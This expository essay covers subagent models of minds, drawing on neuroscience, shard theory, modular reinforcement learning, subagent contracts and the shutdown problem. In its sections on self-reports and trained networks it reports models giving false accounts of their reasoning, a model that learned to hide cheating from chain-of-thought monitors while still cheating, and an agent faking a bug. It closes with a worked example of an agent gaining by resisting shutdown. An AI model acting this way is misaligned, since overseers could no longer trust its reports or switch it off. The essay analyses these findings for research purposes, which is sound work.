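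Models can sometimes detect changes to their internal states. In Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In a variant by Gurnee and colleagues, the model named the concept in most trials, but its reply already began with a claim to have detected something, so it only had to supply the name.

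The method finds only concepts that a single word or word fragment can name, and some of its results make no sense to people. A pattern may therefore fall outside the J-space because the method missed it, even though the model can report it.

These experiments show that models give incomplete or false accounts of their own processing, but they do not by themselves show competing subagents. Claude's two arithmetic paths help compute the same sum and don't conflict. A model with one goal could follow a professor's hint and leave it out of the explanation. The shoppers could also prefer the right-hand stockings without any internal conflict. Evidence for subagents would have to include separate evaluations that favour different actions, and a report that omits them.

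### Making explanations more accurate

An engineer who builds an agent with an explicit arbiter can give the reporter the record of the votes. In the veto example, the record would show that only Caution vetoed the short session, so tiredness could not explain why it was rejected. The reporter would then know how the agent decided, but it could still misstate the record if it benefits from concealment, so a separate program should compare each report with the record. The record would also omit actions that a filter removed before the vote.

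The report should include dissent as well as the result. For the weighted sum, it might state that the short session beat writing now by 52 to 46, and that Work and Rest each affected the outcome but Caution didn't. A reader can then see that a modest change in Work's or Rest's values might lead to a different choice for the evening.

A reporter without a record can still express its uncertainty by giving each possible cause a probability. If someone later discovers the true cause, the *Brier score* adds up the squared errors in those probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose tiredness is the true cause 60 per cent of the time, and two other causes account for 30 and 10 per cent. A reporter that gives those probabilities averages 0.54, while one that always claims to be certain of tiredness averages 0.80. Scoring reporters this way therefore favours honest uncertainty, but only if someone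 discovers the true cause often enough to calculate the scores.

Penalising bad explanations is riskier because it can teach a model to conceal what it would otherwise have reported honestly, which removes the evidence a monitor would have used. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to leave the cheating out and often went on cheating.

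Training a model to reflect honestly may improve its behavior even when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to write a progress summary. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 meant presenting the fake as real. Suppressing the ethics-related patterns that the training had added to the J-space raised the score to 0.22. So what a model learns to say about its decisions can influence those decisions, which makes it more important that its self-reports are accurate.

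The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the cause it names and see whether the behavior changes. A nap would test whether tiredness was the cause, just as the private draft described earlier tests whether fear of readers was. The hint experiments work the same way, since the researchers could tell that a hint mattered only by comparing answers with and without it.

Even this check can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. Under the veto rule, both Rest and Caution blocked "write now". Removing either veto alone changes nothing, because the other still blocks the action. An engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither had blocked it. Testing every combination of removals takes 7 trials with three subagents but more than 33 million with 25. With a report that listed both vetoes, the engineer could start by removing those two together.

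## Are brains and trained networks built this way?

An engineer who writes an arbiter can record how each subagent votes. Nobody wrote an arbiter for a brain or a trained network, so neither may have separate parts that vote. The evidence of internal competition is stronger for brains than for networks, but in both it supports the existence of competing influences more than that of competitors with their own aims.

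### How one bid wins in the brain

An animal can be hungry, thirsty and in danger at once, but it has only one body. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this the selection problem, which arises when several systems need the same limited resource, such as the muscles, at the same time. They propose that vertebrates solve it with the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain that gives one system access to the resource and blocks the others.

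Part of their argument is that a central switch needs less wiring. If n systems compete by inhibiting one another directly, they need n(n − 1) connections, but only 2n if each has one connection to a central switch and one back. For 100 systems, that is 9,900 connections against 200. A separate switch can also evolve without disturbing the systems that use it. However, the bids it receives have to be on a common scale, and a bad choice of scale sent Simpkins's rabbit into the wolf.

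Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, explain how a bid might win. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, about 60 times a second in primates, which inhibits the brain areas that produce movement. The brain selects an action by quieting the output neurons that hold it back. In the model that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published in 2001, a bid inhibits the output neurons for its own action through the striatum, the main input structure, and excites the output neurons for every action through the much smaller subthalamic nucleus.

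Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the output neurons for each action fire at a baseline rate of 60. Each point bid on any action adds 2 to that rate, and each point bid on the neurons' own action also subtracts 12. An action goes ahead if its neurons' rate falls below 20.

| Firing rate holding back | Bids: eat 6, drink 4, flee 2 | Flee rises to 9 | Flee stays at 2, ten new actions bid 1 each |
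|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 12 | 26 | 32 |
| Drinking | 36 | 50 | 56 |
| Fleeing | 60 | 0 | 80 |

At first the animal eats. When a predator appears, the higher bid for fleeing releases that action and stops the eating by raising the rate for every other action. In the last column, the animal does nothing, although eating still has the highest bid and no bid has fallen, so the system has deadlocked without any veto or quota. The 2001 model avoids this deadlock with a feedback loop that damps the subthalamic nucleus as its input grows, so that extra competitors don't block every action.

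Redgrave and his co-authors also describe dithering, in which an animal eats until its thirst is slightly stronger than its hunger, drinks until the reverse is true, and wastes time going back and forth. A circuit can prevent this by briefly strengthening whichever bid has just won.

The model resembles the highest-bid rule in Humphrys's robot, but it doesn't specify what counts as a bid, so the same switch could carry out either that rule or the weighted sum. If each subagent sends the switch only its favourite action, the person with the essay writes all evening. If the subagents' support for each action is pooled first, the short session wins, as it did under the weighted sum.

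### What the experiments support

The basic release mechanism has good support. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that vertebrates in general share it. The mechanism also fits the finding that stimulating neurons in the basal ganglia can produce a movement immediately, while damage there doesn't prevent all movement. The basal ganglia seem to select movements that other parts of the brain can start.

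Researchers disagree more about two pathways through the striatum. In the classic account, the direct pathway promotes movement ("Go") and the indirect pathway suppresses it ("No-Go"). *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* (Graybiel, 2025) describes experiments in mice in which both pathways were active at the same time. According to *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, more recent models explain this by proposing that the direct pathway activates the chosen action while the indirect pathway inhibits its competitors. If so, the basal ganglia would still select among actions.

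Some findings are harder to fit into the classic account. The indirect pathway inhibits a structure called the external pallidum, so inhibiting that structure directly should slow an animal down. When researchers did this, mice kept moving but avoided the place where it had happened, as if the inhibition were a punishment. Graybiel also describes a second pair of pathways, which start in a part making up about 20 per cent of the striatum. Stimulating the direct pathway in this pair reduces movement and stimulating the indirect one increases it, the opposite of what happens in the classic pair. As a working hypothesis, she suggests that the second pair might correct imbalances in the first.

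The pathways also have opposing influences on perceptual decisions, as van Beest, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2024) report in *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia*. Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, inhibited each pathway in mice that were weighing up evidence. In the part of the cortex they recorded, the two pathways shifted activity in opposite directions along the dimension that distinguished one choice from the other. They did not find the opposite changes in overall activity that the classic account predicts. In the computer model in *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, early activity in the direct pathway led to quick decisions, while early activity in the indirect pathway prolonged deliberation.

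None of this evidence shows what makes the bids, which could come from a system that tracks thirst or from a habit of pressing a lever. Much of it also comes from mice making choices that take seconds, so applying it to someone who has avoided writing an essay for a month is a long extrapolation.

### Bids or evidence?

In 2021 Scott Alexander proposed a Bayesian theory of willpower, in which the basal ganglia weigh evidence about what to do. The brain starts with a strong presumption in favour of doing nothing. One process then adds evidence for whatever has been rewarding before, and conscious reasoning adds evidence for what seems wise. Dopamine represents how confident each process is.

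Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 against writing. Reasoning provides evidence of 4 to 1 in favour, and past experience of writing provides evidence of 2 to 1 against. The odds of writing are then 1/9 × 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 9, and the person does nothing. If a tutor threatens to fail the person tomorrow and reasoning's evidence rises to 40 to 1, the odds become 20 to 9 in favour, and the person writes. If that evidence had stayed below 18 to 1, the person would still have done nothing. Alexander used this threshold to explain why many alcoholics who know they should stop do so only after things have become extremely bad.

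The arithmetic can also be read as bidding. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so reasoning bids 3.69 for writing, while experience bids 0.69 against it and the initial presumption bids another 2.20 against. That leaves 0.80 in favour. An observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the brain was weighing evidence or adding bids.

The same circuit might do both. Humphries and Gurney explain that Rafal Bogacz noticed the 2001 model's architecture could carry out a Bayesian test between several options. Each output would represent the negative logarithm of an option's probability. With three equally likely options, every output starts at 1.10. When the evidence makes one option 95 per cent likely, its output falls to 0.05. An action is released once its output is low enough.

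Sotala thinks Alexander's theory may be much the same as his own, except that it covers how confident each process is but not how much is at stake. Suppose Work is 95 per cent sure that writing tonight would gain 1 point, while Caution sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose 50. Work is far more confident, but its expected gain is 0.95 points and Caution's expected loss is 5. In Sotala's model, the brain gives extra weight to bids about important dangers, so a protector can win even when it thinks the danger is unlikely.

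### Are habits enough?

Some critics think agent-like parts are unnecessary. A person can have several motor programs active at once, such as one for opening the essay and one for opening a browser, and akrasia happens when the wrong one wins. On this view, talk of subagents also does harm, because people may start to treat part of themselves as an enemy, or blame a part for wanting to browse the web instead of admitting that they want to.

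The critics also point out that people can make almost any model of the mind seem true by acting as if it were. So if a therapist asks someone to speak for their fearful part and a voice answers, the answer is weak evidence that the part existed beforehand. The exercise may still help, especially if the person had already disowned the wish that the part expresses.

Sotala concedes in his reply that only some of his subagents plan. Others are "habitual" and mostly carry out strategies that past rewards have strengthened. He chose the word "subagent" to avoid the picture of a single rational agent, and later in the same series of essays he shifted towards "subsystems" and "parts". The boundaries between subagents may be partly a matter of convenience.

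So the dispute is partly about words, but an animal acting from habit should behave differently from one pursuing a goal. In the 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and colleagues showed that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less after the food became associated with illness, even when pressing no longer produced food. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing, so their pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food.

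A rough version of this test would be for the person to dictate the essay on a walk. If Caution is only a habit triggered by seeing the file, dictating should avoid it. If Caution is a part that works to keep drafts away from readers, the person should run into a new obstacle when dictating. Even a new obstacle wouldn't be conclusive, because thinking about the essay could also have become a trigger for the habit.

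### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began developing shard theory in 2022 to explain how rewards shape what a learner comes to want. In their theory, past rewards build up context-dependent influences called shards. For example, a baby tastes juice, the sugar is rewarding, and learning strengthens whatever led to the drink. Later, the sight of a bottle activates the baby's juice shard. The shard favours getting juice, as the baby's model of the world represents it, rather than the taste or the reward signal.

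Shards influence the shared planner instead of voting on actions. If remembering juice has often led the planner to a plan that ends with juice, a juice shard will tend to bring up that memory. It has no special tendency to draw attention to a juice pouch if the planner has never noticed one before, even if noticing it would work equally well. In the usual version, the shards also share a world model, so each is much less of an agent than Work or Caution.

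A person's mood affects which memories come to mind, so different shards could in effect use different models of the world. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* suggests that the shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, and that this could explain akrasia.

The theory has serious gaps. It doesn't precisely define a shard, give a procedure for finding one in a network, or specify how shards' bids combine. Without a rule for combining bids, it can't predict which failures an agent will have. As an account of people, it also has to explain why many human values are highly heritable if rewards create them.

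The boundaries can also be arbitrary. One could describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and its training would be the same. A division into parts is useful only if it predicts something, such as what the network will do when a researcher removes one part.

### Evidence from trained networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

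They found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese. By editing these channels, they could partly redirect the network to places they chose. In related tests, subtracting the pattern of activity associated with the cheese made the network largely ignore the cheese and head for the corner, as one would expect if the cheese and the corner influenced it separately.

This is good early evidence for shards as influences, but not for anything more like an agent. The results can be explained without assuming that the two attractions plan or respond to each other. The network was small, and its training never rewarded choosing the cheese over the corner.

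Evidence about conflicting values in language models comes mostly from their behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models requests that set one legitimate principle against another, and found over 70,000 cases in which the models' responses differed significantly. These disagreements were between models, so each model might still have been consistent with itself.

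In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to favour protective values, such as avoiding harm, in multiple-choice questions. When the same models had to write a full reply to a user, they moved towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy. Shard theory would predict this dependence on context, but it could also arise simply because choosing an answer about a situation and writing to a person are different tasks.

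Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found contrary evidence in *Utility Engineering* (2025). When they asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, larger models had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles. The two findings are compatible, since a model could be consistent within one format and still change its priorities in another. But coherent choices are weak evidence for subagents, because a single utility function would produce them too.

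Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that behaved badly in many areas after training on bad answers in just one. They found an internal pattern linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that measures how close a model is to its usual role as an assistant. The models tended to drift from that role in conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users.

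These patterns depend on context and affect behaviour, as shards should. But one persona may replace another without competing with it. Showing competition would require finding two patterns that favour different actions in the same decision, then changing which action is chosen by weakening one of the patterns.

Reasoning models might seem easier to test, because they write out their deliberations. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asks whether it is time to re-evaluate the theory. One reply in the discussion is that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they don't maximise any single thing or treat reward as their goal. But more intelligence and reflection could make a future model more coherent, until it effectively maximised whichever goals had won the competition. Such a model might also come to understand what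 reward is and pursue it directly.

If that is right, a system could fit the theory during testing and stop fitting it later. It isn't clear that this would refute shard theory, because part of the theory is that planning shards will take power. The person who started the discussion was unsure whether the theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that lists arguments for two actions may be describing a real conflict, or it may be writing a balanced discussion as it learned to do from people. The experiments with hints showed that a model can also leave out what determined its answer.

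### Why have parts at all?

*Selection processes for subagents* suggests that an AI system might develop several agent-like modules if it learned to imitate people with conflicting preferences and its training also strongly favoured systems that optimise. Subagents might also develop because goals are often imperfect stand-ins for what matters. Eating, resting and making friends each help an animal survive, but not if it pursues any one of them without limit. Several goals that limit one another may therefore serve the animal better than any single goal.

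Separate learners can also perform better. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an agent that had to keep four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration, close to a target of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent searched a grid for four resources and had 30,000 steps to learn, without restarting.

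One version was a single network with one combined reward. The other had a separate network for each need, and an arbiter added up the networks' values for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers in all, so the modular agent had no advantage in size.

The single learner needed a long period of random exploration to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners when only 1 per cent of its moves were random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. When the food module takes the agent to food, the water module sees a new part of the grid and may learn where water is.

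Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The single learner earned reward for reducing its total shortfall, which was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four levels' deviations from target. Suppose three levels are each 1 point off target and the fourth is on target. Correcting one of the three reduces the shortfall from √3 to √2, for a reward of 0.32. If the fourth level is instead stuck at 20, which is 15 points off target, the same correction reduces the shortfall from √50,628 to √50,627, for a reward of about 0.002, roughly 140 times smaller. A module would have earned 1 for the correction in either case.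 A single learner that received the sum of the modules' rewards would have kept its incentive to correct the other levels and might have coped much better.

The conditions suited the modular agent in other ways too. All four needs had the same target and starting level, so the modules' values could be added up without problems of mismatched scale. Both versions used a discount factor of 0.5, which was best for the single learner. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps only about 0.1 per cent of its value, so the modules' egocentric forecasts had less chance to create attractors.

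The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that the advantages held in various simulated environments, and that modular agents still did well as the number of conflicting needs increased. It suggests this may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". These benefits are a reason evolution might have favoured such a design, but the simulations can't show that it did.

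### Which failures need agent-like parts?

Most of the failures described so far don't depend on whether the parts are agents.

| Failure | What it requires of the parts |
|---|---|
| Majority cycles and contradictory judgements | Conflicting rankings or beliefs |
| One need overwhelming another | Conflicting values on mismatched scales |
| Coalitions that form through reward | Habits that earn reward only when they act together |
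| Actions that never reach the ballot | A learned aversion, or no part that proposes them |
| Deadlock | Conflicting evaluations under a demanding rule |
| Attractors | Forecasts in which each part expects to be in control |
| Present bias from averaging | Different discount factors |
| Mistaken self-reports | No conflict, only a reporter without access to the decision |
| Vote trading, strategic gatekeeping and wars of attrition | The ability to anticipate or respond to other parts |

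Only the last row requires parts that take account of one another. The two attractions in the maze network could produce a deadlock or an attractor under the wrong decision rule, but there is no sign that they could trade votes. Some remedies also require such parts. An engineer can rescale a habit's bids or remove a filter whether or not the parts understand anything, but an agreement about future votes works only if the parts can keep it, and a habit can't.

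## Can subagents contract their way into one coherent agent?

Subagents that can plan ahead and keep their promises can make *contracts*, which are binding agreements about how they will vote in future. With enough contracts, they might come to act like a single agent with one utility function. Some researchers expect capable agents to develop this way. Others hope they won't, because they want to build AI systems whose preferences never fit into one utility function, so that people can switch them off.

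### Committees in which everyone has a veto

An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if it has no preference between two options and some small improvement to one of them wouldn't create a preference. If the agent were indifferent, any improvement would. The veto committee in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, which keeps whichever pizza it already has, is an example. Suppose it still keeps its pizza when the other one comes with a free olive. No utility function can describe its choices, because the function would have to assign both pizzas the same utility, and adding the olive would then make the committee switch.

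This committee needs only two members, one who cares about pepperoni and one who cares about mushrooms. Wentworth argued that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The committee also avoids money pumps because its members can veto trades, as in the earlier example.

Wentworth had financial markets in mind as well as people. Traders refuse deals that would make them worse off, but which deals they accept depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among them. But the committee is only a description of behaviour, so an agent could act like a committee of two without containing two subagents.

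### Two people and a pizza

Nate Soares later pointed out that the members could sign contracts, and Wentworth concluded that he had missed something. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which John Wentworth and David Lorell have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
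| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by swapping to anchovy first, they are stuck with mushroom. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance that John will drop his veto if David drops his.

Whether this helps them both depends on the offers they get. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, with all five toppings equally likely. They end up with sausage 48.8 per cent of the time and cheese 0.8 per cent of the time, whatever they agree to. The contract changes only their chances of ending up with the other three toppings.

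| Who drops a veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.4% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Only John | 5.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3.13 | 2.96 |
| Only David | 10.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Both | 5.6% | 29.6% | 15.2% | 3.06 | 3.10 |
| John, and David with probability 7/9 | 5.6% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 3.07 | 3.07 |

The last row shows the randomised contract that Wentworth and Lorell propose. As soon as John and David sign, a random draw settles whether David has to drop his veto. They choose the probability so that anchovy stays as likely as before and only 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so nobody has to compare the strength of David's preferences with John's.

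Dropping both vetoes for certain would also benefit both of them with these offers, but it might not with others. If David had many chances to lose his anchovy and John had few to lose his mushroom, David would give up more than he got back.

### From toppings to a utility function

The general argument starts with any three options, A, B and C, related like the toppings. The agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B, which Wentworth and Lorell call *strong incompleteness*. The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q.

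Raising p makes C more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C rarer than it originally was, the members keep p at 1 and lower q until C returns to its original frequency, which is how David's 7/9 arises. If it makes C more common, they keep q at 1 and lower p. Because C's frequency changes smoothly, some value of the lowered probability must restore the original frequency. The net effect is to replace some A with B.

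If the preferences contain no such trio, one can sort the options into groups, with no preference between any two options in the same group. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, and z is another option in y's group. The agent must then prefer x to z. If it had no preference between x and z, the three options would form a forbidden trio. If it preferred z to x, it would also prefer z to y, which is impossible because y and z are in the same group. The groups therefore form a single order, and numbering them from worst to best gives a utility function.

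So a strongly incomplete agent can always improve its results by completing its preferences, and an agent that can't improve this way already has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that contracts push a committee towards becoming a single utility maximiser. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it.

A pizza may be valuable for what it can be traded for. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a vegetarian will offer a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, and nobody will trade for pepperoni. Mushroom is then worth 3.4 to David and 3.6 to John, more than pepperoni is worth to either of them, so a contract that replaced mushroom with pepperoni would hurt both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest using these trading values instead of the values in the first table, but the trading values change as offers run out and the members learn more.

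The members are also inconsistent, since they consider the future when they sign a contract but ignore it when they trade. That makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. Finally, an agent with many gaps in its preferences can fill them in many ways, so the members have to bargain over which to choose, and the gaps remain if they can't agree.

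### Planning without completing the preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to be a committee that keeps whatever it has unless everyone approves a change. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) describes an agent that compares whole plans, rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest.

Suppose such an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse than ending up with pepperoni, so the agent rejects that plan. It has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so it may end up with either. It avoids the loss that David and John suffered without having to form a preference between the two.

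Petersen proves that agents following this rule never choose a plan that is worse than another available one. The proof also covers a wide range of cases with uncertain outcomes. So the loss in the pizza example comes from combining incomplete preferences with a habit of sticking to the status quo, not from incomplete preferences alone.

One worry is that the agent might still complete its preferences in practice, by sticking to one plan after another until it has no free choices left. Petersen and Eric Chen answer with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked either at the start. This answer doesn't cover an agent that meets options it had never thought of. For some of these cases, Petersen proves that some of the agent's preferences stay incomplete however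 many choices it faces. These proofs leave out chance events, which real agents can hardly avoid.

### Obstacles to a contract

Two subagents may fail to agree on a contract even when both would benefit from it. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent worthwhile deals. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure that a sale would be worthwhile. Without outside money, no procedure that both would join voluntarily can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

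For example, suppose Work wants to buy an evening from Rest, and each values it at somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when Work's value is at least 2.5 higher than Rest's. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gain.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the pizza, since the randomised contract depends only on the order of each person's preferences and the frequency of each offer. But John gains slightly more if both vetoes are certain to be dropped, while David gains slightly more from the randomised version. If neither knows how badly the other wants a deal, each may hold out for the version he prefers, and they may sign nothing. An engineer who can read both subagents' values could avoid this by writing the contract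 for them.

Negotiation also takes time and effort. The randomised contract is worth about 0.05 per pizza to each person, so it isn't worth much effort for one evening, though over 100 evenings it would bring each of them nearly 5. Most economists think that real markets don't behave like one utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, somebody should be able to arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. But the contracts may be missing because arranging them would cost more than they are worth.

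Different beliefs can also block a deal. If David is sure that nobody will offer them mushrooms, he thinks John's concession is worthless, so he won't accept any chance of losing his anchovy. Bets might rescue the deal. The members would then become one agent, but the weight it gives each of them would change with events. Andrew Critch's work on agents that serve several people shows that an efficient agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. If David and John start with equal weights, and David put the chance of a mushroom offer at 10 per cent and John at 40 per cent, then a mushroom offer leaves David with a fifth of the weight and John with four-fifths.

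Values can change too. *Coalitional agency*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who later decides that souls don't exist. Suppose the believer had promised this goal a third of the votes. It is unclear whether those votes should lapse or go to a related goal, such as avoiding torment in this life. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that subagents could commit to a policy for responding to new information, but somebody would have to foresee what kind of information might arrive.

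The last obstacle is enforcement. Suppose David and John have both dropped their vetoes, and the first offer is anchovy. With two offers to go, David averages 3.08 if he keeps the contract and 3.36 if he breaks it by refusing pepperoni. In a computer program, an engineer can delete David's veto. A mind without such an enforcer needs some other reason to keep its promises, particularly when keeping them means giving up a lot and the subagent that made them was much less intelligent than the one that has to keep them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This resembles Ainslie's account of willpower, and it may be just as fragile. Ngo leaves whether agents would reason this way as a question for research.

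### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

Suppose the subagents overcome all this and merge. If they all use the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem, mentioned earlier, makes the merged agent's utility for any outcome x a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + a constant

where each u is a member's utility and each w is that member's weight. If the merged agent also prefers whatever all the members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

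The reason is how expected utility treats gambles. Each member values a fair coin toss between two pizzas at the average of its own values for the two, and the merged agent must do the same. A formula that always turns the members' averages into the merged agent's average has to be a weighted sum.

With equal weights, David and John's merged agent values mushroom at 1.5, anchovy at 2 and pepperoni at 2.5, so it would accept both swaps that David and John used to veto. This ranking holds for any weight on David between one-third and two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, anchovy and pepperoni tie, so the merged agent doesn't mind how often it swaps one for the other. The randomised contract is one way of breaking the tie.

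Wentworth and Lorell's argument leads to some utility function, and by Harsanyi's theorem that function will be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem gives the members no reason to merge.

### Lasting coalitions

Ngo thinks a weighted sum is too inflexible. Suppose Work and Rest have ten free hours to divide, and each values every hour equally. The merged agent gives all ten hours to whichever subagent has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the hours are divided, so the slightest incentive could make it give them all to one side. It never prefers an even split. Work and Rest could toss a coin for the hours, but the loser would have good reason to back out.

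When offered the coin toss, a committee of vetoes can also violate a principle called Negative Dominance, which allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Suppose the alternative to the toss is a compromise that wastes two hours and gives each subagent four. Both subagents prefer the toss, which gives each of them five on average. But the committee doesn't prefer either result of the toss to the compromise, because the loser would veto it.

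*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with Independence for agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options. Under Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never changes which one the agent prefers. The paper uses the conflict to motivate a search for a decision theory without Independence.

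Ngo proposes that subagents form a lasting coalition instead of merging, and settle their disputes by *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each subagent does best by following the rules. One example is "I cut, you choose". Work divides the ten hours into two parts and Rest picks one, so Work has no reason to divide them unfairly. Subagents could agree on such a procedure without knowing what they will later have to divide, whereas a full contract would have to cover every case. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo adds that even simple subagents could keep the influence they secured early, as childhood goals still affect what adults do.

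Ngo's critics reply that the example is an unfair test of weighted sums. An agent that values every hour equally should be happy to gamble for all ten. But if each extra hour is worth less than the one before, sharing gives a higher weighted sum. For instance, if each subagent values its hours at the square root of their number, an even split is worth 2.24 to each, or 4.47 in total, while giving all ten hours to one of them is worth only 3.16.

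Another reply is that an inefficient coalition leaves its members worse off than they need be. An outcome is on the *Pareto frontier* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If the members can use coin tosses, every outcome on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. So members who insist on reaching the frontier will end up acting like one utility maximiser, sometimes after an initial coin toss to decide which one.

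Ngo answers that subagents may be unable to reach the frontier safely. A married couple might do best in theory if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to this, because nothing would make that spouse keep doing so. Couples and countries accept some inefficiency to keep power divided. Subagents could also exaggerate their preferences to get a better deal from the merger, so a weighted sum based on their own reports is unreliable.

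One critic thinks coalitions are unstable, because the members could always pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. Ngo replies that this would be very inefficient. Suppose two subagents have ten hours to divide, and each values its share at the square root of the number of hours. A random leader takes all ten, which gives each subagent 1.58 on average, compared with 2.24 from sharing equally. But if every hour is worth the same, picking a leader at random gives each subagent the same average value as sharing.

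The disagreement is mostly about trust. If an engineer can inspect the subagents' utilities and prevent anyone from changing them, a merged agent can do at least as well as a coalition. If subagents can hide their values, or whichever one takes charge can stop caring about the rest, there may be no terms on which they would agree to merge. Nobody has yet proved which arrangement such subagents would choose, and Ngo describes the idea as speculative.

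### Agents that people can switch off

The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent indifferent between a short run and a long one would prefer the long run as soon as it offered one more paperclip, and might then resist being switched off.

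In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) works through an example in which the agent wants only to make paperclips and people want to shut it down.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

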